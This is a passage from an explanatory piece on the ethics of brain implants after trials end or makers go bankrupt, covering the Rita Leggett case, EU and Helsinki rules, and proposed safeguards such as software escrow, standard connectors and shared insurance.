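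The end of a trial can have a similar effect. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that read her brain activity and warned her of likely seizures. She came to see it as part of herself. NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant although she wanted to keep it. Ienca and two colleagues later asked whether such a removal could violate human rights. Most discussions of psychological continuity are about the effects of a working device, but in her case losing the device disrupted her sense of self.

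A closed-loop stimulator might keep running for years after its maker closed, but nobody could adjust it once the last compatible programming device broke. For some patients with DBS, a flat battery that nobody can replace could lead to the dangerous withdrawal described earlier. If the stimulator used a learned controller, another company could perhaps keep the locked network running but could not safely retrain it without the original data and tests.

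Current rules offer limited help, since approval for sale doesn't guarantee support for the rest of a patient's life. Since January 2025, makers in the EU have had to give at least six months' warning if they expect to stop supplying a device and this could cause serious harm, but they don't have to keep supplying it. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of medical ethics, asks trial sponsors to plan before a trial begins for continued access afterwards for participants who still need a beneficial treatment, though an ethics committee can approve exceptions. Higgins and colleagues (2026) have published recommendations on responsibility after neural implant trials in Australia, which they describe as the first for a specific jurisdiction.

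Under a binding duty, regulators could make a company deposit its software, designs and programming tools with an independent body, which would release them if the company failed. They could also require standard connectors, so that another maker's battery and pulse generator would work with electrodes already in the brain. A protected fund or insurance policy could pay for repairs, replacement or removal, and sponsors could tell trial patients before surgery which of these they had paid for.

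The cost of supporting users would fall most heavily on small companies. If a basic support team cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), a company with 350 users would spend about $5,700 a year on each, while one with 10,000 would spend $200. Strictly requiring every company to provide support could therefore prevent some useful trials. Insurance shared across the industry would spread the cost, although large makers would then pay for small ones' failures. Either way, the money has to be set aside while the company still has it, because patients are unlikely to get the support they are owed from a bankrupt maker.
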